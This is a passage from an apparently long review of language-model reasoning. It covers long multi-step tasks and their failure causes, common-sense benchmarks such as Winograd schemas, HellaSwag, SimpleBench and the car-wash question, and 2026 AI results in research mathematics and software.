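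The errors came mainly from copying the board rather than choosing the move. In a long row of identical red checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Small transformers have similar trouble copying lists of repeated symbols. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi all have different numbers, which may be why voting worked so well there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

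When a model handles each step separately, it also cannot recover from a wrong move, because the next request starts from the wrong board. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, tries to prevent this by looking ahead. If several attempts at a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves in a row from both the current position and the one before it. The program throws out any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the next move by a vote among the rest.

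This works because a step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another. With 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

With 13 checkers of each colour, a puzzle of 195 moves, o4-mini never succeeded with ordinary voting but solved 76% of the puzzles with LEAD. With 17 of each colour, or 323 moves, GPT-5.2 solved none with ordinary voting and 80% with LEAD. In the GPT-5.2 test, LEAD used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, roughly 21 times as many as ordinary voting.

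The hard steps also differed considerably between models, so the difficulty probably comes from the particular model and not the puzzle. A general procedure for copying a row shouldn't fail at a few specific positions, so these errors suggest that the models copy with a method that works for most boards but not all.

### Carrying exact values through 196 calls

In the million-move experiment, an outside program stored the position. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested whether a model can do this itself. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and the task was to compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 32-character code.

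MD5 is a useful test because similar texts have completely different codes, so a model cannot work out a code by interpolating between texts with known codes and has to carry out every step. The researchers also avoided well-known examples whose codes the model might have memorised.

The calculation keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, each with up to ten digits, and updates them in 64 rounds. In each round the model made three calls to small programs that did the arithmetic. With two more calls at the start and two at the end, it made 196 calls in total. The model had to copy the right numbers into each call and then reassign them for the next round. The old d becomes a, the newly calculated number becomes b, the old b becomes c and the old c becomes d. If the four numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new one is 9, the next round starts with 4, 9, 2 and 3.

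Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 were exactly right. If errors were independent, this would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. Another 71 sessions with the same provider produced no code. Some of these were development runs that the researchers stopped early, so 21 out of 105 is not a fair success rate either. The researchers describe all these counts as provisional.

Success depended heavily on whether the model could read its own earlier reasoning. gpt-oss-120b writes its reasoning in a separate channel, which some providers' software deletes between calls. When this happened, the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Its input still contained the results of earlier calls, but no longer its notes on which number belonged where and which round came next.

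The model still failed early when the researchers moved its reasoning, word for word, into its ordinary messages. Training has probably taught the model to treat only the original reasoning channel as its working notes.

This seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose reasoning models did well without their earlier reasoning because the running totals were still visible in their earlier answers. In the MD5 task, some of the information the models had to track was only in the reasoning.

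Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic programs with a second copy of the model, which calculated each result three times and took a vote. The copy sometimes made arithmetic errors, but correcting all of them didn't fix the runs in which the first copy had mixed up its numbers. Keeping track of the values was therefore harder for the model than doing the arithmetic.

### Four causes of failure

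A model can give a wrong final answer because it gets a step wrong, loses track of the current state, stops early or follows a bad plan. These errors need different remedies, and we can't distinguish them by scoring only the final answer.

In a wrong step, the model has the right values but gets the wrong result, for example by calculating 18 − 6 as 13. Panda and colleagues checked the steps of ten models that usually showed their work and found that such arithmetic errors were the most common first mistake. Some results were only slightly off, and when the researchers accepted those within 1% of the right value, the share of steps that one model, Magistral, completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. This looks more like estimation than exact calculation. Voting can remove wrong steps if they are random, and a calculator can remove them altogether.

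Lost state means that the model performs the right operation on the wrong values, or skips a step because it has lost its place. These errors rose from 22.5% of first mistakes on the shortest procedures to 36.3% on the longest. In the MD5 runs, the most common error was mixing up the four numbers after a round. Several failed runs also jumped from round 39 to round 48, which no successful run did. A calculator can't help here, because it would still be given the wrong values. The remedy is to store the values outside the model or to repeat them clearly in its input.

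Some models stop before they finish. In Panda and colleagues' test, missing or unreadable answers made up 28.8% of the incorrect answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that breaks off its list of moves gets the same score as one that makes an illegal move, even if it had made no mistake until then. Stopping early depends partly on training and settings, and a program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step can often prevent it.

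A bad plan can fail even if the model carries out every step correctly. Most of these experiments can't test for this, because the researchers supplied the plan. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied planning with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model had to answer questions by following links between facts, and it often chose a first link that looked promising but didn't lead to the answer. When the researchers forced it to start with a correct link, choosing the best-looking link at each later step worked as well as looking ahead, but every method failed when they forced it to start with a bad one.

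Keeping several promising routes open helped only a little, since the routes were still ranked by how good they looked at the time. Looking a few links ahead helped much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is different from planning, and they treat a chain of thought as a series of choices that each look best at the moment. That description may fit the small model they studied, but reasoning models can consider later consequences in their chain of thought and abandon a poor start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with five pairs and a boat for three suggests that they don't always succeed.

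None of these studies tested a frontier model from late 2026. The newest commercial model they tested is GPT-5.2, from late 2025, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at low reasoning effort. The collapse points reported in the Tower of Hanoi dispute are for 2025 models and may be far out of date. The closest evidence for a newer model is GPT-6.1 Sol's high score on 1,000-digit sums. But a sum requires carrying only a single digit from one column to the next, which is much easier to track than four ten-digit numbers or the positions of 20 disks.

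## Tests of common sense

Common sense here means knowledge of objects, people, time and goals that people rarely state because they expect everyone to have it. When we hear that a delivery truck overtook a school bus because it was going so fast, we know that "it" is the truck. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) uses a sentence of this kind to show how common sense resolves ambiguity. Long calculations are hard because one wrong step spoils the answer, but common-sense questions usually take only a step or two. The hard part is noticing what the answer depends on, and a calculator can't help the model do that.

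### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with pairs of nearly identical sentences. They are called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972. In the best-known pair, "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", but means the suitcase when "large" is changed to "small".

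The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that always chooses the nearest noun, or relies on any other clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, is therefore right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Levesque's rules also excluded sentences that could be solved by word association. A racing car couldn't replace the delivery truck in the example above, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

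As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), programs made little progress at first. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six entries scored 58% on similar pronoun problems. Language models trained on large amounts of text then improved quickly. On the standard set of 273 sentences, the best score rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, compared with about 92% for people. The November model had extra training on similar problems, but GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without it.

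Some of the sentences were easier than Levesque intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so word association is enough to tell what "it" refers to. Researchers found 37 such sentences in the set. But a program that solved only those and guessed the rest would score about 57%, so the easy sentences can't explain a score of 90%.

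### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

WinoGrande (2019) was meant to be a larger and harder version of the test. Online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a filter removed those that simple statistical classifiers could solve. The best model scored 79.1% at first, compared with 94% for people, but by 2021 another model had reached 91.3%. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt.

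The filter also weakened the test by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no partner. Without the partner, a clue unrelated to common sense can point to the right answer every time.

HellaSwag replaced a test called SWAG, in which a model had to choose the most likely of four endings to a short description. People scored 88% on SWAG, and BERT, an early language model from Google, soon reached 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings without the descriptions, it still got 74.8% right, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 60.4% even when they also scrambled the words in each ending. A program had written the wrong endings, and BERT had mostly learned to recognise the program's style.

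HellaSwag used a better program to write the wrong endings and repeatedly replaced those that BERT could spot. People scored 95.6% on the result, and the best model at the time scored 47.3%. The test stayed hard only until models improved. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues gave the questions to Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, and it got about 92% right. When they hid the description and showed only the four endings, it still got about 70% right.

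Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked all 10,042 HellaSwag questions for faults, and a sample of its judgements was compared with people's. It found wildly implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions and more than one correct ending in 8%. A high score on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence of common sense. But Qwen's score rose by about 22 points when it could see the descriptions, so it did use them.

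### Ernest Davis's criticism

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the original Winograd schemas and later became a leading critic of such tests. According to Chizhov and colleagues, his 2023 survey of more than 100 common-sense benchmarks found widespread quality problems. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Gary Marcus, give examples from WinoGrande. One item mentions "round tables" and "square tablecloths", then asks which were square. Another can be solved because "anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together.

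Their broader criticism would apply even to a test without faulty items. The designers had assumed that a program, like a person, would need common sense to work out what a pronoun means. The schemas also cover only a small part of common sense. Only one, for example, involves reasoning about what somebody knows of another person's beliefs. And a program can pass a multiple-choice test without giving reasons. At the time, models that chose the right noun often couldn't identify the correct explanation for their choice.

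Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can test common sense adequately. They suggest longer tasks, such as answering open questions about a document or carrying out a new task from spoken instructions. Critics can dismiss any test once a machine passes it, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had already warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence. GPT-3's success without special training is harder to dismiss as the result of such tricks, although it still covers only pronouns.

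### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a newer test with 213 questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, and a model's score is its average over five attempts. Nine people without specialist knowledge scored 83.7%. When Claude Fable 5 was released, SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* still reported that people beat every model, but by September 2026 this was no longer true. The last two scores below come from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

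| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.8% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (September 2026) | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |

Guessing would give about 17%, so GPT-4o did hardly better than chance. The comparison with people is imprecise because only nine people took the test and each answered just 25 questions, which gives the human average a margin of error of at least five points either way. Given that margin, the best models are about level with these people, and it is impossible to tell from this test which are better.

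### Altered riddles

In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the father dies. At the hospital the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. If we change the story so that the mother dies in the crash, the obvious answer is that the surgeon is his father. But nearly all the wording is the same, so a model that relies on resemblance to the original might still say "his mother". Altered arithmetic problems test models in a similar way, while an ARC-AGI puzzle has no familiar answer for a model to repeat.

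Recent models make such mistakes much less often. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) describes a homemade test of 94 short prompts, including altered riddles. In May 2026 its creator ran GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 at three levels of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Four of the six runs got 93 prompts right and the other two got 92. None of the eight mistakes was on an altered riddle.

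Six of those eight are debatable. Four were on a question about how many people there are after a stage magician pretends to saw someone in half. The expected answer was one, but the models also counted the magician. Two came from the Claude models, which were told to say "banana" without the letter b and objected that spoken words have no letters. The two clear mistakes were GPT-5.5's advice to wait for a runaway pet rock to come home and GPT-5.4's answer to a question that had become famous three months earlier.

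### The car-wash question

In February 2026 people on social media began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post said to walk.

Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, then put the question to 53 of them. Only 11 said "drive" on the first attempt, Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. In ten attempts, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, said "drive" every time, GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models never were. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive", so many people also get it wrong, at least when they answer quickly.

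A model can give the right answer without taking the car into account. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this more carefully by pairing each question with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. A model that always answers "drive" gets the original question right but fails the new one.

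They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, with at most a few words' difference within each pair, and used only those on which people agreed. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the action the requirement calls for, such as driving. A perfect model would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
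| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people, although the human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the questions. Most models had more trouble setting a requirement aside than noticing it. The exception was questions in which an object has to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question. On those, the ten models chose the right action only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they said "drive" only 46% of the time.

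### Why "walk" can win

Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open models preferred each answer as the distance grew from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used the score

s = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive"),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. As a comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near.

All seven models' scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for the coffee shop. Needing the car only lowered the whole curve by a roughly constant amount. If a model treated the need for the car as a rule, its score for the car wash should instead be negative at every distance.

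For example, suppose that a short distance adds 5 to the score and the need for the car subtracts 3. The total is 2, so "walk" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as "drive", and the model outputs "walk", the wrong answer, about 88% of the time. If a longer distance adds only 1, the total is −2, and the model outputs "drive" about 88% of the time. It gets the second question right only because the car wash is further away, which shouldn't matter.

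Six of the seven models behaved like this and switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its score also fell as the distance grew. Its answers were correct because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

### More reasoning and warnings

More reasoning usually helps on SimpleBench. On the November 2025 leaderboard, DeepSeek V3 scored 18.9% and R1, the reasoning model built on it, scored 30.9%. But o1 gained only 3.4 points when its reasoning effort rose from medium to high, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.5 points from its reasoning mode. The test's standard prompt already tells models without a reasoning mode to think step by step, which may partly explain why Claude's gain was small.

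What a model reasons about seems to affect its accuracy on the car-wash question more than how much it writes. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several conditions. Its accuracy was 0% without instructions, 30% with details about the user's car and where it was parked, and 85% with instructions to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. In a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same instructions produced the right answer in all 100 trials when used alone, but at most 30% of the time inside a long prompt from a commercial product.

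Extra reasoning can also fail to correct the mistake. *The Carwash Test* reports that ChatGPT 5.4 still answered "walk" in its extended thinking mode. Li and colleagues found that telling four models to think step by step changed how well they distinguished the paired questions by at most about one percentage point.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol pump. The requests include numbers that can lead a model to start calculating. Two models caught many more of the traps when told to check first whether the task was possible, and also when warned that a request might be impossible. But warnings can make a model reject requests that are possible. SaliTrap can't detect this because all its requests are impossible,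 so a model that rejected too many requests would also score better.

Li and colleagues' pairs can reveal this problem. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, it was 31 percentage points more likely to apply requirements that no longer mattered. Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed.

### Familiar wording, physical experience and effort

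Models may make these mistakes because they interpolate in a latent space where similarly worded questions are close together. "Walk" is a sensible answer to most questions about whether to walk or drive a short distance, and the car-wash question resembles them. The distance curves fit this explanation well, as does Wu and colleagues' finding that models fell for more traps when the request contained more numbers. But neither study identified the relevant training examples or defined the space in advance, so their evidence is weaker than that from the cipher tests, in which researchers had estimated how common each task was.

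Another explanation is that models lack experience of the physical world. If so, we would expect them not to know that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in one answer that the car might have to go through the wash, but still chose "walk". Wu and colleagues took traps that four models had noticed but gone along with, and asked the models about the relevant fact by itself. The models were right more than 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, since they had already noticed those traps, and it doesn't show what they knew about the ones they missed. Models also fell for traps that need no physical experience, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes.

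Physical experience, or at least better vision, may matter more when the question includes a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. These errors don't explain the car-wash answers, because seeing a picture correctly is a different problem from noticing an unstated requirement.

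Too little effort is part of the explanation, since reasoning models do better on SimpleBench and stating the task first helped Claude so much. But it can't explain every failure, because some models wrote long answers and still recommended walking. The evidence best supports a combination of familiar wording and poorly directed reasoning. The wording suggests an answer, and the model corrects it only if its reasoning covers what the person is trying to achieve. People may make the mistake for a similar reason, so the mistake alone doesn't show a difference between people and neural networks.

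### What handpicked failures cannot show

A striking failure shows that a model can make a certain mistake, but not how often. If a model gets one easy question in 1,000 wrong and people ask it a million of them, they will find about 1,000 failures and share the funniest. SaliTrap deliberately overrepresents failures too, because it was built from requests that a strong model had already got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided only 44.5% of SaliTrap's traps, but in Li and colleagues' pairs it chose the right action every time a requirement applied. The tests also differ in format, and neither score measures how often the model would fail in everyday use.

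Even a low error rate can matter to someone who relies on a model repeatedly. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* come in 136 groups of four similar questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a group right. Faisal reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026) that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. These results are close to what the pⁿ rule predicts, since 0.96⁴ is about 85% and 0.98⁴ about 92%. The errors therefore look more like occasional slips than an inability to answer whole groups of questions.

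Published examples also stop working as tests. Winograd schemas lasted about nine years, WinoGrande and SimpleBench about two, and SWAG a few months. Five models could already answer the car-wash question reliably within days of its becoming famous, and in May 2026 five of the six runs in the homemade test got it right. Publicity may explain some of the later success. When Opper asked a similar question in a later poll, Sonar Pro recommended taking the car and cited an article about the car-wash test. A correct answer to the original question is now weak evidence of common sense, but the much lower score on the question about new tires suggests that some models had learned the example without learning to check where the car has to be.

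## What models achieve in research mathematics and software

Most of the tests described so far used questions with known answers, but an open mathematical problem has no known answer for a model to repeat. Proving a theorem is also an exact multi-step task, because one invalid step can ruin an argument of hundreds of steps. New proofs by language models are therefore hard to explain if the models only blend texts they have seen.

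However, a problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had studied this problem for nearly 80 years, according to OpenAI (2026), and this time Bloom signed a paper supporting the result.

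### The October results and local smoothing

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that the company had tried its latest internal model on about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly 9% of them. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

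*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. It supplied complete proofs for 42% in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider such corrections normal in frontier mathematics. A partial result on the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, failed because of a sign error.

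Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about waves. A wave can focus very sharply for a moment, but the conjecture limits how sharply it can focus on average over a period of time. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a shape containing a needle pointing in every direction must have full dimension, even if it has zero volume. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture only in 2025, and the new proof covers every dimension.

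The models found the proof on 18 October, a Lean version followed the next day, and OpenAI published both on 26 October. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. It concerns whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example of such a polynomial:

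f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. For x₄ it is 0.5² = 0.25, and for x₃ it is 0.1² = 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect otherwise, so its influence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02.

The conjecture is that some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of the polynomial and d is its degree. If so, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential unread bit until the remaining bits hardly matter. It can then estimate the quantum computer's answer for most inputs with only polynomially more reads.

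PSI's research system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and produced a complete proof on the third day, which Lean verified. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

People at PSI built the system and chose the problem. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he doesn't know how much the system contributed compared with the model inside it. The proof also builds on earlier ideas by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. In August, four researchers proved a special case for quantum algorithms that read their input in a fixed number of parallel rounds. They later read the new proof and told PSI that it "draws on and extends several lines of work".

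### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. We can estimate the number of primes up to n by adding up 1/ln x, which is roughly the chance that x is prime, for every whole number x from 2 to n. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count differs from this estimate by at most about √n, apart from smaller factors, which is about 10⁸ for n = 10¹⁶. One of OpenAI's October results gave a weaker limit of about n^(7/8), or 10¹⁴ for the same n.

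Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis in November after months of work. By Alpöge's account, reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem and steered the work towards a setting in which two ideas might combine. Near the end, Claude made a suggestion that Alpöge considers crucial. The October results needed much less guidance. Most came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

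The proof also relies on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics in Lean that people built over several years. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day of the proof's release, dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it.

Marcus argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was impressive but led to little outside chess. The proof does depend on unusually good tools and an expert guide. But Claude is a general language model that also writes ordinary software, whereas Deep Blue played only chess.

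### Counts of problems and benchmark scores

Individual successes could be luck, so broader counts are useful. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included proofs for 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models had ranked as most important.

Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most were general proofs. Counterexamples are sometimes easier to find than proofs, because a computer can try many candidates and only one has to work, so an AI record made up mainly of counterexamples would be weaker evidence of long reasoning.

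FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems, and later models did much better. FrontierMath checks only final answers, so a high score doesn't show that every step was valid. But because the problems are chosen in advance, nobody can report only the successes.

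### Large software projects

The Riemann proof is also evidence of what models achieve in software, because Lean is a programming language. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof's 17 million lines compile without errors. At a rate of one uncorrected mistake per thousand lines, it would have contained 17,000 mistakes.

Translating an existing program into another programming language would be weaker evidence against interpolation than a new proof, because the old program already contains the plan for the new one. Chollet's description of a language model as a store of programs fits this task well, but it fits less well with the precision the task requires, since code that only resembles a correct program may not run.

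Researchers also measure how long a task a language model can finish when it works as an agent, using tools. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and found the task length, measured by how long people took, at which a model succeeds half the time. This length was about an hour for the best model in March 2025 and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace it would have reached eight hours by December 2026, and agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A 50% success rate is far from reliable, and these tasks have clear goals that many everyday jobs lack.

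### Why models can prove theorems and still slip in sums

The main reason seems to be that a system can check a proof or a program and repair it. The pⁿ rule applies only without corrections. If each step succeeds with probability p, but a checker rejects every wrong step and the model can try again, it eventually completes all n steps, after an average of

n / p

attempts. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, that is 2,000 attempts, while the chance of getting every step right the first time is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. For the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, even a 95% chance of success without corrections would require no more than about three errors per billion lines.

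This calculation assumes that the plan is sound and that the model can produce each step. A checker can reject a false step but can't supply the idea for the next one, so checking explains the finished proof's accuracy much better than its originality.

Checking also makes it worthwhile to attempt a whole problem many times. If a model has a 10% chance of proving a theorem and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who asks for a sum and gets a single answer doesn't have this advantage.

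Training probably helps too. Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that code and mathematics give clear training signals, because code either runs or doesn't and a proof is either correct or not. But clear signals can't be the whole explanation, because long sums are even easier to check. Developers may have little reason to train models to add hundred-digit numbers without written steps when a calculator can do it easily.

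The contrast is also smaller than it looks, because many of the arithmetic tests used older models or didn't allow written steps. When allowed to write out its steps, GPT-6.1 Sol got most 1,000-digit sums right in November 2026. Models also still make mistakes in research, such as the sign error in the Hodge result. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several results without one had failed.

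### Recombination of known techniques

A proponent of the interpolation view can reply that these proofs recombine known techniques, and experts' descriptions often support this. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of one of the October theorems. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the new proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and adds tricks "probably known, in some collective fashion" to specialists in other fields. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper behind the n^(7/8) limit on primes describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture applied number theory to geometry, and one expert told The Decoder that number-theoretic constructions had more to offer geometry than anyone suspected.

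Human mathematicians also combine known techniques, so recombination doesn't distinguish them from neural networks. Recombination also differs from blending, because the parts have to fit together exactly and a model has to find out how. Halfway between two pictures of a cup there may be a third picture of the cup, but half of one proof followed by half of another usually proves nothing. To call recombination interpolation, we would have to define in advance which space contains the known proofs and what it means for a new proof to lie between them.

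One possible test is whether models can contradict the views that dominate their training text. The best possible method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps. The school method takes n³, and many experts believed that ω was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this. In November 2026 OpenAI's model proved that ω is exactly 9/4. This is strong evidence that the model was not just repeating the common opinion, although it may still have used familiar methods to reach the result.

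Another test is whether the proofs contain new concepts, though what counts as new depends partly on how well people understand it. In October a model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, at first called the code at the centre of the proof "alien craziness". By the end of the month, after studying it with colleagues, she described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard tool, so the construction now looks less alien, but Moshkovitz still regards it as the proof's innovation.

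The best test of whether the model depends on resemblance to known proofs would compare the problems it solved with those it didn't. If it does, it should do better on problems close to the existing literature than on equally hard ones further away. OpenAI's 4,000 attempts could provide the data, but researchers would need to know which problems the model failed on and agree beforehand on how to measure distance from the literature.

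The reply is hardest to refute if its proponents accept that the whole system does more than interpolate. Chollet already makes an exception for systems that search while they work on a problem. On this account, the network suggests steps that resemble those in its training data, and search and checking turn the suggestions into something new. This fits the published facts about all three proofs. But accepting it means giving up the strong claim that systems built on language models can only interpolate between known cases. It also leaves open how good the network's suggestions have to be for the search to succeed.

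### Selected successes and hidden failures

Public reports cover successes much more than failures. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted, but nobody knows how many attempts other laboratories have made. Anthropic described one unsuccessful attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, but that attempt had produced a related result. Attempts that produce nothing are less likely to become public.

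However, selection alone can't explain the eventual proof, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Earlier, critics could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test.

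A model's failure to solve a problem in a few hours is also weak evidence of what it could do with more time or a different set-up. Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release and assumed that the company had tried it. If he was right, OpenAI's model failed in October on a problem that another system solved within weeks.

The Riemann proof may eventually show more clearly how much of its argument is new, but its written version runs to about 60,000 pages (Landymore, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). For now, the proof of the n^(7/8) limit is a better place to look for new ideas because human experts have already worked through it (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

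Most of these results also come from a model combined with other software, expert guidance or both. The unit-distance result comes closest to being the work of a network alone. Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model used only its chain of thought, without Lean. But the model could still write at length, reread its work and abandon bad ideas, which a single forward pass can't do. OpenAI published only a summary of this chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders can't see how many failed approaches came before the proof.

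## Hybrids that pass exact work to calculators, interpreters and solvers

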